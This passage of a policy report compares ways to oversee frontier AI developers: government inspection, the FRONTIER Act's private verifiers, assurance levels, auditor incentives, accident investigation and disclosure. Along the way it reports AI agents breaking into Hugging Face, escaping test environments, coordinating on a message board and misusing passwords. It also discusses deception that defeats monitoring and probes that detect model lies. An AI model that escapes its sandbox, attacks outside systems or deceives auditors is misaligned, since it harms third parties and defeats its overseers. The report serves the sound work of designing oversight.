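Even without an agreed measure of danger, inspectors can also establish many useful facts, such as whether the developer tested the build it released, whether a test machine can reach the internet, and whether staff ignored an alert. They can hold the company to its own framework, as the examiners do at Unicorn, but the company can weaken that framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The group therefore wants binding federal minimum standards, which again raises the question of who knows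 enough to write them.

So the objection limits what inspectors can conclude. They could report that the developer of the office agent exceeded its 1 percent limit on password misuse, but they would need a better standard to judge whether 1 percent was safe.

#### Cost and delay favor large companies

According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments a company must run beforehand, and little from the regulator's decision. In medicine, a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which helps explain why large companies dominate. An AI regulator that demanded similar evidence could protect the leading AI companies from competition.

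The usual proposal for sparing small developers the burden of tests and audits is to exempt them, but that helps only until they grow. Khan compares the tests and audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leaders. A regulator can also help small companies through the process. At the European Medicines Agency, the approval rate for small and medium-sized applicants rose from 40 percent in 2016 to 89 percent in 2020. The Ada Lovelace Institute credits such help with part of the rise, though better applications or an easier mix of medicines could also have contributed.

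How much delay oversight causes depends on its design. Unicorn's testers get 30 days, which is more than a quarter of the interval between major models if one comes out every 110 days or so, and the company needs a second test before public release. Inspectors can read records while engineers keep working, so they needn't cause any delay. But inspections take staff time, and a small company has fewer people to spare, so the cost objection applies to inspection too, though less strongly.

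#### Approval resembles censorship

The free-speech objection barely applies to inspectors who read existing records. For a government that wants an approval system, the AI Now group suggests that controlling a product's sale may raise fewer First Amendment concerns than controlling its marketing, the trigger for the FDA's rules on drugs.

### Objections to inspection itself

#### Too few skilled officials

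Christoph describes the AI Office as significantly underresourced and calls its unit for the most powerful models small, without giving a headcount. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. By comparison, the Ada Lovelace Institute put the staff of Britain's nuclear regulator at about 700 and that of its civil aviation regulator at more than 1,000.

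The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, which *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) calls too small to assess models systematically. Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, 12 developers would need 120 to 144 resident examiners. If each cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, the annual total would be $36 million to $43 million, excluding the separate testers.

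A government could afford this, and the industry could perhaps afford it more easily. Unicorn spends more than $100 million a year on training, so a fee covering its own team of 12 would add less than 4 percent to that. Finding the people is harder. Khan expects an agency would have to recruit from the leading developers, since hardly anyone else has the expertise, and doubts that faster hiring rules would close the pay gap. Wills hopes some experts would accept less money for the chance to make decisions in the public interest.

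A shortage of experts is a good reason to start with a small inspection program. An agency could also have auditors compare the records and reserve its few AI specialists for judging whether the tests were any good.

#### Capture

Bennett concedes that supervision makes regulatory capture more likely than other kinds of regulation do. Supervisors have wide discretion and keep most of what they learn confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they have become too lenient with the companies they oversee.

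Companies can also gain influence through a regulator's funding. Company fees covered about half of the FDA's $8 billion budget in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which sees fees as a way to protect a regulator from politicians. AI Now sees them as a source of company influence, because the FDA has to submit its budgets regularly to the companies that pay the fees. A legislature could reduce both risks by fixing the fee in law for several years, so that neither the companies nor the government could cut it after an unwelcome inspection.

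Bennett recommends rotating staff, delaying their moves into industry, and conducting "horizontal" examinations, which look at one issue across several companies. Suppose one team asks every developer how it isolates its test machines, and finds serious faults at four of the five. If the resident examiners at the fifth have never reported any, that company may be unusually careful, or its examiners may have stopped looking. The agency can send someone else to find out which.

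Regulatory capture is at least as dangerous under an approval system as under supervision, since an approval is worth more to a company than a clean inspection report. But outsiders can see and criticize an approval, while a supervisor's leniency may go unrecorded.

#### Political use of access

An administration could use inspections to punish a developer whose chief executive had criticized it, or whose chatbot gave answers it disliked. It wouldn't need to find any wrongdoing, because repeated demands for documents would occupy the company's staff and a leaked email could embarrass the company. Wills accepts that supervisors might use their discretion arbitrarily.

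Fixed thresholds, like those that bring Unicorn under the law, prevent officials from choosing whom to inspect, but officials could still treat one company more harshly than the rest. The agency could publish how many requests and visits each developer receives and explain large differences. An expiry date, such as the nine-year limit, gives Congress a chance to end a scheme that officials have misused or steadily widened.

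Politics can influence AI oversight even when regulators have no statutory inspection powers. Developers in the United States now submit models for vetting voluntarily, an arrangement Sexton describes as ad hoc governance in which the White House ultimately decides. A statute with deadlines and a right to go to court would give a disfavored company more protection than it has now. But it matters a good deal whether the statute includes a veto, because an official who can delay a company's most important product for a month has far more power to extract favors than one who can only ask for its logs.

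### What would settle the argument

Supporters of inspection have to show that a developer's records reveal dangers that outside testers would miss. The investigations of OpenAI suggest that records do. Testing a model can't reveal that staff traced an alert to a hacking test in June and let the test continue. But those investigators arrived after a famous break-in and knew roughly where to look, whereas a routine inspector would not.

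A fairer trial would have two teams examine the same series of releases without talking to each other. One would test the models, and the other would read the records and interview staff. Suppose the testers found 12 serious problems and the inspectors found 10, with 4 on both lists. Inspection would then have added 6 problems that testing had missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many problems there were in all:

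12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together, the two teams found 18 different problems, so they would have missed about 12 more. This estimate assumes that a problem the testers find is no more likely than any other to turn up in the records. If some problems are easy for everyone to find, the true total is higher. Someone who didn't know which team had found each problem would have to judge its seriousness, since finding 6 missing signatures would prove very little.

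Opponents have to show that inspection reduces safety overall. They could count the hours that safety staff spend on inspectors and find out what work those staff put off. They could also compare internal reports from before and after inspections began, to see whether employees had stopped writing down bad news, and count leaks from the regulator. An inspection that took 2,000 hours of safety staff's time, about one person's working year, would be worthwhile if it led the company to close an open route from its test machines to the internet. The opponents would be right if it took twenty working years and only improved the company's paperwork.

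## Private verifiers, incident investigators and public disclosure

Many opponents of a state inspectorate still want someone outside an AI company to check its safety work. Private auditors could check it, investigators could examine what went wrong after an accident, or developers could publish enough for outsiders to judge them. Each option would need fewer officials than permanent inspection.

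### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for private verification is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. OpenAI backs the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

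A developer's duties depend on its size, measured over the previous three years. Each tier adds to the duties of the one before.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
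| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, argues that tying the rules to spending spares smaller innovators from red tape. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if companies learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

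The annual auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework, and the verification organization would also judge whether the framework is good enough. In the invented case of build 118, an auditor should find that the company released a model nobody had tested for password misuse. A verifier should also ask whether a 1 percent limit made sense if password misuse could lead to a catastrophe.

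#### How verification would work

A would-be verifier applies to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and must describe its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The developer must then give it the unredacted records and the access to staff and systems that the assessment reasonably requires. The developer may impose security rules, but the verifier's report must describe any serious limit on its access.

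At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before the Under Secretary sees it. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials can ask for the full report and the evidence behind it, so they could obtain any test-run logs the verifier had copied.

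If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of that determination. A hesitant verifier could therefore still make the referral weeks after first seeing the evidence.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs new findings to renew it. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

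The maximum penalty for most other violations is $1 million a day. A developer that denied its verifier access for a year would risk about $365 million, which a very rich company might pay to hide something worse.

#### Problems in the bill

The verifier has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass this test while being very dangerous. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to its users and has a 1 percent chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 people. If the verifier valued each life at $10 million, the expected loss would be:

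0.01 × 10,000 × $10 million = $1 billion

The model would pass easily.

Victims of such a catastrophe could rarely sue the verifier, because the bill makes licensed verifiers immune unless their willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. There is a decent reason for the immunity: a single lawsuit could bankrupt a small nonprofit, and few organizations would take the work without protection. But the main penalty for a careless verifier would then be losing its license, which could happen only if officials noticed the carelessness.

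The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report safety incidents. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still enforce general consumer protection law, so a suit like California's against OpenAI could probably go ahead. The ban on state rules has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Unless Congress changes the dates, there could be several months when neither set of rules applies.

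### Four levels of assurance

An audit can involve three weeks of testing a chatbot or several years of work inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical access | What auditors can find | What they would probably miss | Rough cost | Forecast in January 2026 |
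|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks or months with one system and some internal papers | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps in documents | Anything the company hides; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible already |
| 2. Moderate | Several months, samples of logs, staff interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results | Faults outside the sample, secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
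| 3. High | Several years, with any system or decision open to question | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

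A level 1 auditor would probably have accepted the sign-off for build 118, because auditors at that level take most of what the company tells them on trust. Level 2 auditors check whether the company followed the release procedure and whether the model they tested is the one customers use, so they should have caught the mismatch.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Level 2 now looks feasible where a developer cooperates. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence. In October METR began getting "employee-like access" at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in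 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

The forecasts for levels 3 and 4 assumed that large investments would begin soon, and some of the necessary technology, such as reliable proof of what each chip has computed, still needs research. The access in the FRONTIER Act closely resembles level 3. But level 3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, and under the bill the developer chooses and retains its own verifier.

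Private auditing isn't obviously cheaper than government inspection either. A resident team of 12 federal examiners, at the $300,000 each assumed earlier, would cost $3.6 million a year, about as much as a level 3 audit. The stronger argument for private firms is that they can pay AI specialists more than a government can, and they can change their methods without waiting for a new rule.

### When the company pays the auditor

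The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Before their study of inspections, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this arrangement at 473 plants in a two-year experiment, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

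For the other half, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the auditors' incentives:

- the regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- technicians measured some of the same chimneys again to check the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit on particulate matter (soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did, so about half of all plants exceeded the limit but were reported as compliant. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

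This is strong evidence that auditors skew their reports in favor of clients who pay them, and that a regulator can largely stop it. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the plants got all the changes together. AI auditors might behave better than Gujarat's, since the leading ones are nonprofits with reputations to protect. They might also behave worse, since no meter reading can expose a false report about a model.

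The FRONTIER Act bars a developer from paying its annual auditor according to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor could still favor a developer in the hope of being hired again the next year. The bill lets the Under Secretary order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which could work like the repeat measurements in Gujarat if officials picked the cases at random. Auditors could also be paid from a central fund. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body, Rubio-Licht writes, after Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed one similar to the body that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could collect fees from every developer and assign the auditors.

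#### Who decides what gets published

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would be free to publish their findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported a month later that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which could discourage other staff from speaking frankly to the evaluators.

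Disclosure is difficult partly because, as another person told Reuters, the facts a company most wants to keep secret can be the ones an outsider needs to judge the risk. For example, describing how engineers trained an agent to stop misusing passwords would help rivals, but without that description outsiders can't tell whether the training is likely to last.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. METR had better terms for its report on the four companies. They could veto the release of unpublished evidence but had no editorial control. A company can still weaken a conclusion by withholding the evidence for it. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators backing that no private contract can, because the government would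 get the unredacted report and the Under Secretary could review any redaction that other officials thought too broad.

Verifiers can also depend on people other than their clients. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. On the government side, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Political pressure of this kind is a good argument for private verifiers, but it would be a weaker one under the FRONTIER Act, because the Commerce Department would also license the verifiers.

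### How much an auditor needs to see

Developers would find it easier to admit auditors who needed less access. Goyal and colleagues, who used small neural networks called probes as auditors, also tested whether more data or computing power can make up for shallow access. They varied each probe's size, the number of questions allowed and the level of access to the model, from its answers alone to its hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps between question and answer.

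Data and computing power mattered more than access in the test for unequal treatment of two groups, which used 1,650 small models. This makes sense because each additional answer improves the estimate of an average. Access was decisive for catching swapped answers, which was tested on 1,500 small models. The early hidden layers helped most in that test, perhaps because they retain more of the question the model actually received.

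The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Giving the probe access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to more layers added little. More data and computing power helped modestly. For types of lies that weren't in the probe's training data, deeper access sometimes didn't help at all, but using a larger probe still did.

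A developer that refuses to let an auditor look inside its model could sometimes compensate by allowing more questions, but not when the auditor suspects it of faking the answers. The probes had an advantage over real auditors because the probes were trained on thousands of examples already labeled as honest or dishonest.

None of the three tasks involved a company's documents. Goyal and colleagues suggest that researchers could extend the method to documents and logs, but nobody has done so yet, and the numerical results don't apply to company records. The general lesson of the second result probably still applies. An inspector who suspects that a test log is false learns little from 10,000 more pages of it and would do better to compare it with records kept by someone else. For a question about averages, like how often staff skip a required test, a larger random sample of ordinary records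 may be enough.

### An accident investigator for AI

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It can subpoena evidence, and the airline has to preserve the wreckage and records. The NTSB doesn't write the rules or fine anyone, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to help it find the cause.

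Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, proposed a similar federal body for AI in *The Guardian* in September 2026. In the passages quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they point out that nobody had examined the Hugging Face attack except with OpenAI's consent. The proposed body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it could open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger and could investigate only that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and a single agency would lead so that companies didn't face several investigations at once.

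With a subpoena, the outside investigators at OpenAI could have gone beyond the questions the company agreed to and the logs it chose to supply. They could also have asked why staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June.

An independent investigator can also examine the regulator. After the Boeing door plug blew out, the NTSB criticized the aviation regulator as well as the manufacturer. An AI inspectorate that had visited a developer a month before an accident would find it awkward to report that it had missed the cause.

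The weakness of incident investigation is that it begins after the harm. If the first serious accident is irreversible, even a careful report on its causes will be of little use. At OpenAI, 51 days passed between the first sighting of the agents' message board and Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in. An inspector who read the alerts in that time might have had the tests stopped.

The investigator also has to learn that an incident happened. A plane crash is hard to hide, but an AI agent can break into a server without anyone outside the company noticing. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Congress could widen the grounds for an investigation to cover near misses, including any escape from a test environment. That would catch more problems early, but if there are dozens of escapes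 a year, the investigator would have to choose which ones to examine and would begin to resemble an inspectorate.

### Disclosure without inspection

Without hiring inspectors, a government can require developers to disclose their safety frameworks, test results and incidents. Officials then hold fewer secrets that hackers could steal, and have less chance to harass a company they dislike. Many more people can also read the disclosures than an agency could employ. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law over GPT-5.3 Codex only because OpenAI had to publish a framework that outsiders could compare with what it did. A published promise also has legal force, since a company that breaks it may have deceived its customers.

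Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies rather than models fits this approach well. Some dangers come from a company's wider conduct, such as how it protects its training methods or uses an unreleased model in its own research. A company-wide framework can cover these dangers, while a duty to report on each model at release would miss them. Applying the law only to companies that spend a great deal on AI research would also exempt start-ups. Both men contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so they may well want more than disclosure, although its contributors didn't have to endorse every claim in it.

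Brundage and colleagues think disclosure alone can't produce well-founded trust. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, and most readers couldn't interpret the rest. A developer might truthfully report that its model refused 99 percent of dangerous requests, but only an expert with the list of requests could tell whether they were realistic.

Oversight also depends on what the law requires developers to report. California law apparently did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the case to argue for better rules on sharing information. The FRONTIER Act would close much of this gap by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas California's law counts it only if someone is injured or dies.

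Even a better definition would not reveal which companies are ignoring it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public knows about the break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face had detected the attack and announced it five days before OpenAI came forward. But victims can't always be relied on to reveal incidents, because most have weaker security teams than Hugging Face, and some incidents have no outside victim.

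Employees can fill part of the gap. California's law forbids developers to punish staff responsible for handling safety risks who report a catastrophic danger, and large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Employees can reveal things that logs don't record, such as a manager telling the team not to write something down. But whistleblowers risk their careers and sometimes valuable shares, and an engineer who sees only one part of a system may not realize what it means. The FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protections, which is strange for a bill that relies so heavily on learning what companies know.

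### Which combinations are compatible

Public disclosure can be combined with almost any other form of oversight, because inspectors, verifiers and investigators all need published promises to compare with what happened. Private verifiers can also work with government inspectors, as the private auditors of medical device makers do with the FDA. An AI regulator could accept verifiers' reports in place of routine visits if it repeated a random sample of each verifier's tests and had the power to enter the developer's premises when the results disagreed.

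The door plug case suggests why an accident investigator and an inspectorate should be separate bodies. They would also need a rule about evidence, because an engineer who expects her interview to reach prosecutors will say less, even to an investigator who only wants to know the cause. Congress could keep these interviews confidential while leaving the logs available to everyone with a right to see them, so that a company couldn't hide a record by giving it to the investigator first.

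Sharing the experts would be harder. Arnold and Llerena want METR to help investigate accidents, but METR already assesses the risks at Anthropic and has worked with the other leading developers. If a model escaped from a test environment that METR had approved, METR would be investigating its own mistake. So few groups are qualified that a strict ban on doing both jobs might leave nobody to investigate. A workable rule might bar a group only from investigating a company it had assessed in the past two years.

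The FRONTIER Act is compatible with a federal inspectorate but not with one run by a state. Congress could later give federal officials a right to enter laboratories and question staff, and the verifiers' reports would help them decide which ones to inspect. New York's new AI office would lose most of its purpose, because the state could no longer require developers to report incidents or open their safety practices to outside assessment. Even federal inspectors couldn't shut down a model they thought imminently dangerous, since the bill reserves that decision for the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee whom the president can dismiss at will.
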